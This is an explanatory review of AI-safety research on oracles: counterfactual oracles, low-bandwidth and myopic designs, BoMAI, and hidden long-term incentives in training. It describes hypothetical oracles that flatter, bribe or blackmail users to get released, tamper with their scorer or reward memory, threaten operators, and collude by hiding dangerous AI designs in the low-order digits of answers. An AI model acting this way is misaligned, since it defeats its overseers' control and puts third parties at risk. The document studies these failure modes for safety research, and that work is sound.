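# Whether counterfactual and myopic oracles still recommend resource acquisition and other instrumentally convergent steps

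## Oracles, planning questions and instrumentally convergent steps

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. People read the answers and decide what to do about them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. In computer science, an oracle is instead a black box that instantly solves a decision problem, as a reader points out in a comment on *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment.

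Researchers became interested in oracles because an AI that acts freely in the world looked hard to make safe. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future by goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved considerably harder than people expected, so they looked at the narrower case of a system that only answers questions, and found considerable challenges even there.

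Bostrom (2005) had given the reasons for optimism some years earlier, in a mailing-list post headed *Re: Passive AI*. He compared two goals that a designer might have to specify. One is to remake the world as humanity would, on reflection, want it. The other is to find the most accurate answer to a question within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. The second seems much easier to specify. People could ask such a system for drugs against cancer, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI. Before acting, they could also ask it what would happen if they did various things.

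The post was a reply to Michael Wilson, another member of the list, who agreed that an oracle would be easier to build than the alternatives but thought it would still be extremely dangerous. Wilson argued that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it optimise reality through them. Bostrom's answer was mostly about who should have the right to ask. He said that terrorists should not, and that a wise asker could choose questions that make later steps safer. This does little to address Wilson's point, which also applies to well-meaning askers. A planning question is one whose answer is a course of action for people to carry out, and an oracle that answers such questions can have large effects on the world without acting directly.

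### Instrumental convergence

The worry about what such plans would contain comes from an older argument about AI systems that do act. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose utility function (the measure of how good each outcome is for it) rewards only winning games against good players. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It also has a reason to get more computing power to search for moves, and more money to pay for chess books and tutors. Because its utility function doesn't penalize theft,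 this gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks if necessary.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name and form. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise the chances of achieving a goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five:

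- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present goals from being altered;
- cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and more information;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into what the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

Other authors add keeping one's options open to the list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of the items can be grouped as power, since staying in existence, knowing more and owning more are all ways of being able to do more. An instrumentally convergent step, such as gaining resources, gaining influence or preventing interruption, is one that helps with many different goals.

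The instrumental convergence thesis describes a default, to which particular goals can be exceptions, and it doesn't require agents to have a special drive to acquire resources. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory article on a forum mirror, compares this to air travel, where everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they had a drive to buy tickets. The same article warns against assuming that a step is convergent just because it is better than doing nothing. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but so would a $400 one. We can predict with some confidence that a good strategy will acquire resources somehow, but we can predict much less about how. Philosophers also dispute how much the thesis predicts about real agents. Tarsney, replying to recent sceptics, concludes that it has at least an element of truth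 but may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power until we know its final goals. Several researchers have tried to settle the matter with theorems, which are discussed later with the question of why high-scoring plans acquire resources.

All of this concerns agents, and an oracle that writes down a plan need not be one in the relevant sense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a useful distinction, though for another purpose. Bostrom's statement does not separate a claim about what would help achieve a goal from a claim about what agents will actually pursue. Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument, thinks the second is much harder to establish. An agent has several values and weighs them against one another. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank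 even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

The first claim matters most for a written plan, because a step can enter the plan if it would help to reach the goal in the question, whether or not the system that wrote the plan pursues anything. The scruples Thorstad describes belong to a whole person. If a plan is judged only by its chance of reaching the stated goal, fairness doesn't affect the judgement unless the question or the rule for picking a plan includes it. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. Once somebody has imposed an end, and the system has to pursue it over a long period in a particular environment, certain enabling conditions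 become necessary to it. On this account, the necessity comes from the end and the environment together, and a person asking a planning question supplies the end.

Bostrom's list changes a little when applied to plans instead of agents. A plan that people will carry out depends on the project surviving, which means that its funders don't withdraw, its staff don't leave, and nobody with the authority to stop it does so. The oracle's own survival doesn't especially help, unless the plan involves coming back to it for more advice. Goal-content integrity becomes binding an organisation to its present aim so that a later board cannot change it.

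### The oracle's incentive and the plan's content

An oracle's answer might therefore lead to somebody gathering power in two ways, and most of the technical work on oracles addresses only one of them, the oracle's own incentive to affect the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the box around the oracle is perfect and note that the oracle can still affect the world through its answers. It might flatter, bribe or blackmail its users into giving it more control. In their deliberately pessimistic model, the oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output on the list leads to its release, and release brings the maximum possible reward, so any intelligent oracle picks an output that frees it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that even a system that only answers questions interacts with its environment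 indirectly, which would be concerning if it had any goals in the real world.

Several designs try to remove this incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns reward only in rare cases where nobody reads its answer, so readers' actions cannot affect its reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. It distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events.

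An oracle may also recommend instrumentally convergent steps because they help achieve the goal it was asked about, even if it gains nothing from them. Suppose a company asks a management consultant how to win the largest share of its market within five years. The consultant works for a fixed fee, owns no shares in the industry and will retire the day after delivering the report. The report recommends buying a controlling stake in the main rival against the wishes of its board, then shutting down the rival's competing products. The consultant gains nothing from this aggressive plan, but recommends it because the client asked for market share and absorbing the largest competitor is a fast way to get it.

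Suppose the company had instead hired a second consultant who secretly held shares in the rival and would profit when the bid raised their price. This consultant might have recommended the same takeover even if a cheaper route had been available. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would deal with the second consultant but wouldn't change the first consultant's report.

Such a rule is still worth having because it removes the steps that benefit the adviser and harm the client. With a very capable adviser, those could be the worst steps, since the client would be least likely to spot them. Bengio and colleagues limit their own guarantees in a similar way. The guarantees cover misalignment that arises inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse by people or the safety of goal-directed systems that someone builds on top of it.

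Comparing an oracle to a consultant is too generous to the oracle in one respect. A human consultant draws on things the client never mentioned, such as knowledge of the law, a sense of what the board would refuse to consider, and perhaps a dislike of putting people out of work. Whether anything similar shapes an oracle's plan depends on how the oracle was built and how it chooses among plans.

### Ordinary and dangerous acquisition

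Most instrumentally convergent steps are ordinary. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which people with very different ambitions all do because not filing would interfere with almost anything else they want. A sensible plan for a vaccination campaign will include raising funds and hiring nurses, and an oracle should not leave these steps out. So the fact that a recommended plan includes acquiring resources shows very little. GreaterWrong states explicitly that claims about convergence are not ethical claims, since a step can help with many goals without being good.

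Thorstad uses three cases to show how widely resource acquisition can vary. Almost everybody seeks money through wages, far fewer people would seriously harm others by robbing a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. An argument that establishes the first kind of acquisition does not establish the third, and Thorstad complains that the literature moves from one to the other.

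A step's place in that range depends on three features. The first is scale, meaning how much the plan takes of what other people also need. The second is irreversibility. A company can repay a loan or let a contract lapse, and a court can sometimes order it to sell a firm it has bought, but nobody can restore a rival once the company has closed its factories and its engineers have dispersed. The third is how much control other people lose, that is, whether those the plan affects can still object to it and stop it. The takeover in the consultant's report leaves regulators, courts and customers able to do so, but it would not if the company also quietly bribed the politicians who appoint the regulator. This third feature probably deserves the most weight, because people who can still intervene may be able to limit the scale of a mistake and undo it.

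How far a plan goes in acquiring resources and power depends partly on what is within reach. Bostrom notes that agents may often find further acquisition not worthwhile if they lack technology for gathering resources easily or have competitors of similar strength. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The same holds for advice, so a shopkeeper and a government could ask the same oracle the same question and get plans of very different scope.

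The chess robot collects money for itself, but when people carry out an oracle's plan, the money and influence go, at least at first, to whoever asked the oracle. Bostrom remarked in 2005 that people who could question an oracle would be in a very powerful position. A recommended plan may therefore endanger third parties first. It can also endanger the asker if it hands decisions to automated systems that nobody can later overrule.

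### Forecasts and planning questions

Forecasting questions do not raise these problems in the same way. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's standard example, the oracle predicts a company's share price three months ahead. An automatic system can then look up the actual price and reward the oracle according to how close its prediction was. A forecast can still influence events when people read it, an effect known as performative prediction. If investors trust the oracle, for example, its prediction that a share will rise may push up the price. But a forecast is not a recommendation, even when it accurately predicts that one firm will acquire another.

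A planning question such as "How should we double our share price?" has no single correct answer that events will later reveal. Many courses of action might work, and something has to select the plan that the oracle writes down. Even a modest question about action is hard to check by waiting to see what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work yields useful information only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases where nobody reads the answer.

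Conditional forecasts, which answer questions of the form "what would happen if we did this?", lie between the two. The person asking proposes the action, and the oracle only estimates its results. Such forecasts are closer to plans than they look. GreaterWrong describes a chess oracle that always outputs the move with the highest probability of leading to checkmate. Each of those probabilities is a forecast, but repeatedly picking the highest produces play that a human observer could not distinguish from that of a program trying to win. The oracle gives up a pawn whenever that is the most likely way to reach checkmate. A person who asked an oracle for a thousand conditional forecasts and acted on the most promising would be doing the same thing by hand, but could reject an option at each step. A planning question has the oracle do the search as well as the forecasting.

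Suppose an oracle gains nothing from the effects of its answers. When someone asks it for a plan, will it still recommend that people gather more money, computing power or control than they would knowingly accept, and what determines whether it does?

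## How a counterfactual oracle is rewarded

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is the best-known attempt to build an oracle that gains nothing from the effects of its answers. They begin with a cruder design, in which the operators switch the oracle off after every answer, before anyone reads the answer. This oracle cannot earn reward by persuading people to release it, but it also has no incentive to answer well, because every answer earns the same reward. The operators also switch the counterfactual oracle off after every answer, but on rare occasions a machine scores the answer and no person ever sees it.

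A single question goes as follows:

1. Somebody asks the oracle for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. F can be anything measurable, provided that an automatic system can later find out its value.
2. The oracle outputs a number, o.
3. A random draw determines whether an erasure event, E, happens. Its probability is small; call it ε.
4. Without an erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read o. With an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits until a source chosen in advance gives the true value of F, and pays the oracle a score S(F, o) that depends on how close the answer came.

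The whole reward fits on one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E equals 1 when the erasure happens and 0 when it doesn't.

### Scoring a forecast

S has to be a proper scoring rule. When the answer is a single number, this means the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the modern definition for forecasters who report a whole probability distribution. A rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a higher score from reporting a distribution other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if they always expect a lower score from doing so.

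A common example is negative squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Suppose F is the future price of a share, which will be 10 with probability 0.75 and 20 with probability 0.25, for an expected value of 12.5. The answer 10 is right three times in four and otherwise misses by 10, so its expected score is −25. The answer 15 has the same expected score. The best answer is 12.5, with an expected score of −18.75, because the expected squared error equals the variance of F (18.75) plus the squared distance between the answer and 12.5.

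Armstrong and O'Rourke also let the oracle choose what to forecast. For example, it might name the candidate most likely to win an election and state that candidate's probability of winning. The oracle can be rewarded with 2oF − o², where o is the probability it states and F is 1 if the named candidate wins and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is p, the oracle maximises its expected score by stating o = p, which gives p². Naming a candidate with a 50% chance therefore scores 0.25 on average, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the oracle does best by naming the favourite.

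Proper scoring rules assume that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event, an assumption Boeken and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. An oracle may well violate this assumption if people read its answers. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when a forecast can affect its own outcome, the report with the highest expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can bring the highest-scoring report as close as we like to an accurate one. They prove that this is impossible for forecasts over more than two outcomes. Erasure avoids the problem by making McCarthy's assumption hold in exactly the cases where the oracle is rewarded.

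### Why readers make no difference to the reward

The expected reward for an answer o has two parts. With probability 1 − ε people read the answer and the reward is zero. With probability ε nobody reads it and the reward is the score. Writing 𝔼 for expected value, to keep it apart from the erasure event E, we get:

𝔼[R | o] = (1 − ε) · 0 + ε · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E, o]

If people saw the answer, F might depend on it. In an erasure nobody trades on the answer or obeys it, so F has the same distribution whatever the oracle wrote. In particular, for every o:

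𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E]

Because S is proper, the best answer is o = 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. ε multiplies every score by the same factor, so its size doesn't change which answer is best, but a small ε makes learning slow.

The same reasoning applies to escape. If an output would persuade readers to free the oracle, they see it only after the episode has ended with a reward of zero, so escaping doesn't increase the oracle's reward. In an erasure, the scorer compares the output with F as usual, so an output that departs from the best forecast to persuade someone has a lower expected score.

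This reward scheme requires that the oracle cannot influence the random draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. Squared-error scores are never above zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by preventing erasures. Under a rule with positive scores, it would do best by causing erasures.

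If an event is unriggable and an agent's reward is fixed whenever the event doesn't happen, the agent behaves as if the event were certain. The same paper compares this to a gambler whose payoff is fixed whenever a coin lands heads. The gambler will accept a bet on tails at any odds, as would someone convinced that heads is impossible. A counterfactual oracle likewise answers as if erasure were certain, even if it accurately estimates how rare erasure is.

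### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation in which an oracle had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its only input was which company to predict. When nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did read it, the forecast partly confirmed itself. The company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6, with a published forecast of 6, made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

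The network learned only from erased cases, and its mean squared error on those fell to zero, so its forecasts matched the profit when no one reads the forecast. When people did read a forecast, the actual profit came out 30% above it, so with this design the error on those cases could not fall to zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke did not train an ordinary oracle for comparison, but their profit formula determines what its best answers would be. Under squared error, an oracle rewarded for forecasts that people have read would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, because that announcement produces a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 and earns a perfect score.

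The rule 2oF − o² differs from squared error only by the term F², which the oracle cannot affect in an erasure, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 6 under either rule. If the oracle were scored on published forecasts, its score would be 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as o grows. The oracle would then do best to announce the largest number it could express. Announcing 100 would produce a profit of 64.2, so the forecast would be both manipulative and badly wrong.

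Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests measuring how far an oracle's answer might manipulate events by comparing its prediction assuming the answer will be erased with its prediction without that assumption. The post also shows that the design doesn't need a reward function. A system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can receive a special symbol whenever its output will stay hidden, and the operators can ask for the best prediction given that the symbol has appeared.

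### The same point in diagrams

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion without algebra in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show what affects what, including an agent's decisions and reward. An agent can gain from influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the agent's reward. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from there to the reward, since events determine whether the answer was correct. The oracle therefore has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world.

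Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle with a twin network, a diagram that includes two versions of the world. People read the answer only in the actual world, so an arrow leads from the answer to the state of that world but not to the state of the counterfactual one. The reward depends only on the answer and the counterfactual world. Because no path leads from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

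*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) depicts the training procedure as a coin flip between two modes. In "read mode" the reward is always zero, which removes the diagram's arrows into the reward. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. In reward mode the oracle still has an incentive to influence the world, but it has no way to do so.

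Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasure into the oracle's own calculations. The oracle observes the real world, which Holtman calls the learning world, and uses its observations to build a model of a different world, the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events in the planning world, then displays that answer to people in the real world.

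In this version, the operators don't have to throw away real answers, but learning is harder. The oracle has to predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, which never happens in its records. Holtman suggests that it could learn from cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would tell them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. In his framework, the real erasures in the original design are a type of exploration that supplies the missing data.

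People can also include in the question the assumption that nobody will use the predictor's output. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes asking how likely an event is if somebody deletes the output immediately. It warns that if the assumption contradicts the training data, any probability may appear valid. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests making the assumption more natural by having people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator produces a certain number. They then ask the predictor about the case where it does. An ignored output is then an unlikely event in a world otherwise much like ours.

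### An answer about a world that didn't happen

All these versions describe a world in which nobody read the answer, but anyone who uses the answer has read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". The 30% error in the company experiment is an example.

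Heitzig would rather have answers that stay true once people know them, but a question usually has several such answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer too. Announcing either 10% or 90% would make that the true probability. An oracle that picked one would be making a decision about the founder's future that the question gave it no basis for. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a mathematical rule that leaves it no discretion.

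The objection is serious for an investor who needs to know what a share will be worth after the forecast comes out, but it matters much less for warnings. Holtman points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because people acted on them. A forecast of how many people a flood would kill if nobody heard the forecast is a good reason to evacuate. Plans are harder to score because a plan that nobody reads changes nothing. Scoring one after an erasure takes extra machinery, which a later section describes.

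### Where the guarantee fails

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the design depends on a scorer the oracle cannot manipulate. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, at first thought this would be easy to arrange, because a program that only measures the distance between the oracle's output and an independently produced correct answer seems to offer little to attack. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that an oracle looking for ways to interfere with that machine is as hard to contain as one looking for ways to escape its box.

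Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a neural network, doesn't optimise for such tampering. He thought the real danger was that training would produce a model with a different objective from the intended one. Wei Dai then conceded part of Turner's point. Even a model whose objective is to match the correct answer could achieve it by changing what gets recorded as correct. The operators would need a model that acts as if it had no influence over the record even when it does, which Wei Dai thought a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

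Armstrong and O'Rourke set a second condition, which is that people must not ask another oracle after an erasure. Doing so is the obvious next step, since they still want an answer. If the first oracle can anticipate this, its best answer becomes a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, rather than for a world without oracles.

If the second oracle's published answer is 6 for the company with an unread profit of 6, the profit rises to 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer is 7.8. If the second oracle expects people to read that answer, its own best answer rises to 8.88, and so on. The two answers agree only at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to rule out.

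Operators may find it hard to keep a ban on repeating questions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect them to rephrase a question after an erasure or split it into parts. Answers to related questions can also reveal what the hidden answer was. Even if operators keep the ban, competitors' oracles may be answering the same question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. An erasure at one company leaves the other company's forecast public, so each oracle predicts a world that contains the other's answer, and only self-fulfilling forecasts are stable. If all oracles shared one random draw, an erasure would hide every answer at once, but rival companies would have to agree to share it.

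*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how two counterfactual oracles could also cooperate. Each hides the design of a dangerous AI in the least significant part of its answer, where it barely reduces accuracy. When one oracle's answer is erased, people may still read the other's and build the AI, which then gives the first oracle the maximum reward. The oracles don't need to communicate, as long as each reasons that the other will do the same. The post adds that whether they would cooperate depends on how they make decisions and on the operators' precautions.

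A comment on the post describes a similar failure without any deal. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world in which it is absent. In each simulation, the other oracle's numbers encode a dangerous AI, which takes control of the prices or yields being predicted and makes them encode the same AI. Each forecast is then accurate for the world its oracle simulated. The example shows that such a loop is consistent, but it gives no reason to think real oracles would arrive at one. To address the general problem, *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends also assuming a world in which no other predictors exist or people ignore all of them. Rubi and Johannes think something like this is necessary, but say nobody knows how to train an oracle for a world where oracles cannot exist.

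### Consequence-blindness

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its answer without regard to the answer's effects. Being counterfactual is a separate property, which concerns the world that the prediction describes. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight describes a fictional world, but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could make predictions about a world where nobody reads them, but adjust those predictions to change the real world. Rubi and Johannes's example is an oracle that distorts its answers so that people will ask it easier questions later, which is possible if its reward horizon extends beyond the current question.

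They conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind. Consequence-blind answers score best under the reward formula, but training may still produce an oracle that chooses its answers in some other way. Rubi and Johannes would feel safer with an oracle that didn't know it existed, though they doubt that anyone could reliably remove this knowledge, since an oracle might infer its own existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

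Random erasure gives some protection here. Wei Dai quotes Christiano's argument that if the learner cannot predict which cases will become training data, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the ones where people use its output. The oracle must answer before the draw, so any distortion that makes the answer less accurate reduces its reward if an erasure occurs. The protection is weaker against distortions that barely reduce the reward, such as a message in the last few digits, and where many answers would score equally well. For example, there may be many equally good plans for raising a share price, whereas a strictly proper scoring rule leaves only one best forecast of it.

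If all the conditions hold, Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument shows that the oracle gets no reward from anybody reading its answer. The argument relies on the facts that read answers earn zero reward, that the random draw is independent, and that an unread answer cannot affect F. None of these depends on what the answer says. If somebody found a way to score erased plans by their chance of success, the argument would apply whether or not a plan included a hostile takeover, and the oracle would do best by giving whichever plan scored higher.

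## Episodic rewards and myopic training

The counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer. Other designs let people read every answer but limit how far into the future the oracle's reward extends. An episodic reward depends only on the current question, so the oracle gains nothing from influence that would only help it later. Myopic training applies the same idea to systems that produce many outputs, rewarding each output without regard to its effects on later outputs or rewards.

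### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed one such design alongside the counterfactual oracle. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a list, and the operators make sure in advance that nothing on the list could lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter answers.

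The list supplies half of the question, and the reward function supplies the other half. Suppose L contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the operators want to know which share will do best over the next week. They can pay the oracle

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. With 20 companies, the best choice earns 1, the third-best earns 17/19 (about 0.89) and the worst earns 0. The operators read the answer, act on it if they like, watch the market, pay the reward and end the episode.

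Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial that the oracle's reward stops at the end of each episode. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, but a thousand of them carry enough for a sentence or two. If the oracle's reward were a sum over all thousand questions, it could give up a little reward on the early ones to spell out a message that persuades somebody to release it, then collect the maximum on the rest. Each answer would look harmless on its own. Under an episodic reward, the oracle would lose reward by changing its best answer to carry part of a message, and it would gain nothing in return.

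A summed reward also brings back the incentive to steer people towards easier questions. Rubi and Johannes add that if the sum counts the oracle's errors, the oracle does best when people stop asking it questions.

Episodic rewards give less protection when several oracles work on one question. Suppose the operators trust only messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message, and both gain when people read the whole message.

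The low-bandwidth oracle can also answer simple planning questions, such as which of several research projects to fund. Because success is hard to measure without a comparison, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Here the oracle does gain from what people do with its answer, as long as the results arrive within the episode. If one project on the list would succeed by hiring away a rival laboratory's entire staff, the oracle will name that project whenever it would beat the others, so the person who writes the list has to leave it out.

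Scoring a plan by its results also means the episode must last as long as the plan. If the project takes ten years, the oracle could benefit from influence gained at any time in those ten years. Rubi and Johannes describe the same limit for forecasts, since an oracle with very short episodes has a reason to be accurate only about questions that resolve within them. To reward a long plan quickly, somebody has to judge it before the results are in.

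### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give zero reward. The next episode begins only when an operator comes in and starts it.

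BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over and all its rewards are settled. Power outside the room is therefore useless to the agent, even if it can work out how to get it.

This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation, but BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It considers a huge collection of world-models, programs that predict its next observation and reward, and plans with the one that is most probable given its experience. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, with a probability that depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that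 the true world-model and the mentor's way of acting are among the candidates BoMAI considers, and a collection large enough to guarantee this makes the algorithm far too slow to run.

A world-model can have predicted everything correctly so far and still be dangerous. One model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another might treat it as the number stored in a particular memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the record equally well. Under the second model, however, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting some process that changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal influence diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well.

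The proposed solution is to make BoMAI favour models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Each model gets a working memory of ℓ cells for predicting events within an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. The model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory within an episode start with lower probabilities. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world.

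A "benign" model is roughly one where an episode's rewards don't depend on any effects that the agent's actions in that episode have outside the room. According to the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

The theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues don't prove this, but they offer some indirect evidence from a public leaderboard of game-playing and control programs, where programs that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. The theorem doesn't cover BoMAI's behavior in early episodes. For those, they argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends the reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

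Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, including in the extended version of their paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The exception applies to what the agent itself pursues. They also expect people to ask BoMAI for research agendas, which is one reason they give for having a human rather than a program decide the reward. An operator who scores a research agenda will presumably consider how well it would work outside the room. If the most promising agenda involves taking over other institutes' budgets and the operator gives it the highest score, BoMAI does best by writing that one, even though it would gain nothing from the takeover.

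The operator's judgement is also the only check on quality. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They consider this failure tolerable because an unambitious agent leaves people free to experiment. For example, after a proposal turns out to be faulty, a team could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next one.

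A more serious worry is that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" replies that the operator could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. This is a good answer to threats, but it doesn't help with plans, because people request plans in order to carry them out.

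### How long-term incentives can return

BoMAI is myopic by definition, but a neural network is myopic only if its training makes it so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how easily this can fail in learning systems that change the people or data they later encounter. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. An incentive to change the readership in this way is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. The paper investigates which changes to the training procedure would reveal such an incentive.

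One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent passes the test if it defects anyway, because a myopic agent should ignore the next round.

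A simple learning algorithm that counted only the current reward passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, with small random changes to their settings. Each learner's algorithm was as myopic as before, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round were earning more when the selection took place, so they were more likely to be copied.

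Agents sometimes cooperated even when selection happened after every step, so longer-term selection was not the only cause. Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action, also failed in three of five runs without any selection between learners. In those runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. This happened because an agent's current move tends to match its previous one, so cooperation usually occurred in rounds that followed cooperation. Rewards were higher in those rounds, and the algorithm attributed the difference to the current move.

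The proposed fix, called context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so each learner's cooperation benefits the next learner to arrive. This brought cooperation close to its original level, but it still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every step. The fix did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also shifted readers' interests faster and further.

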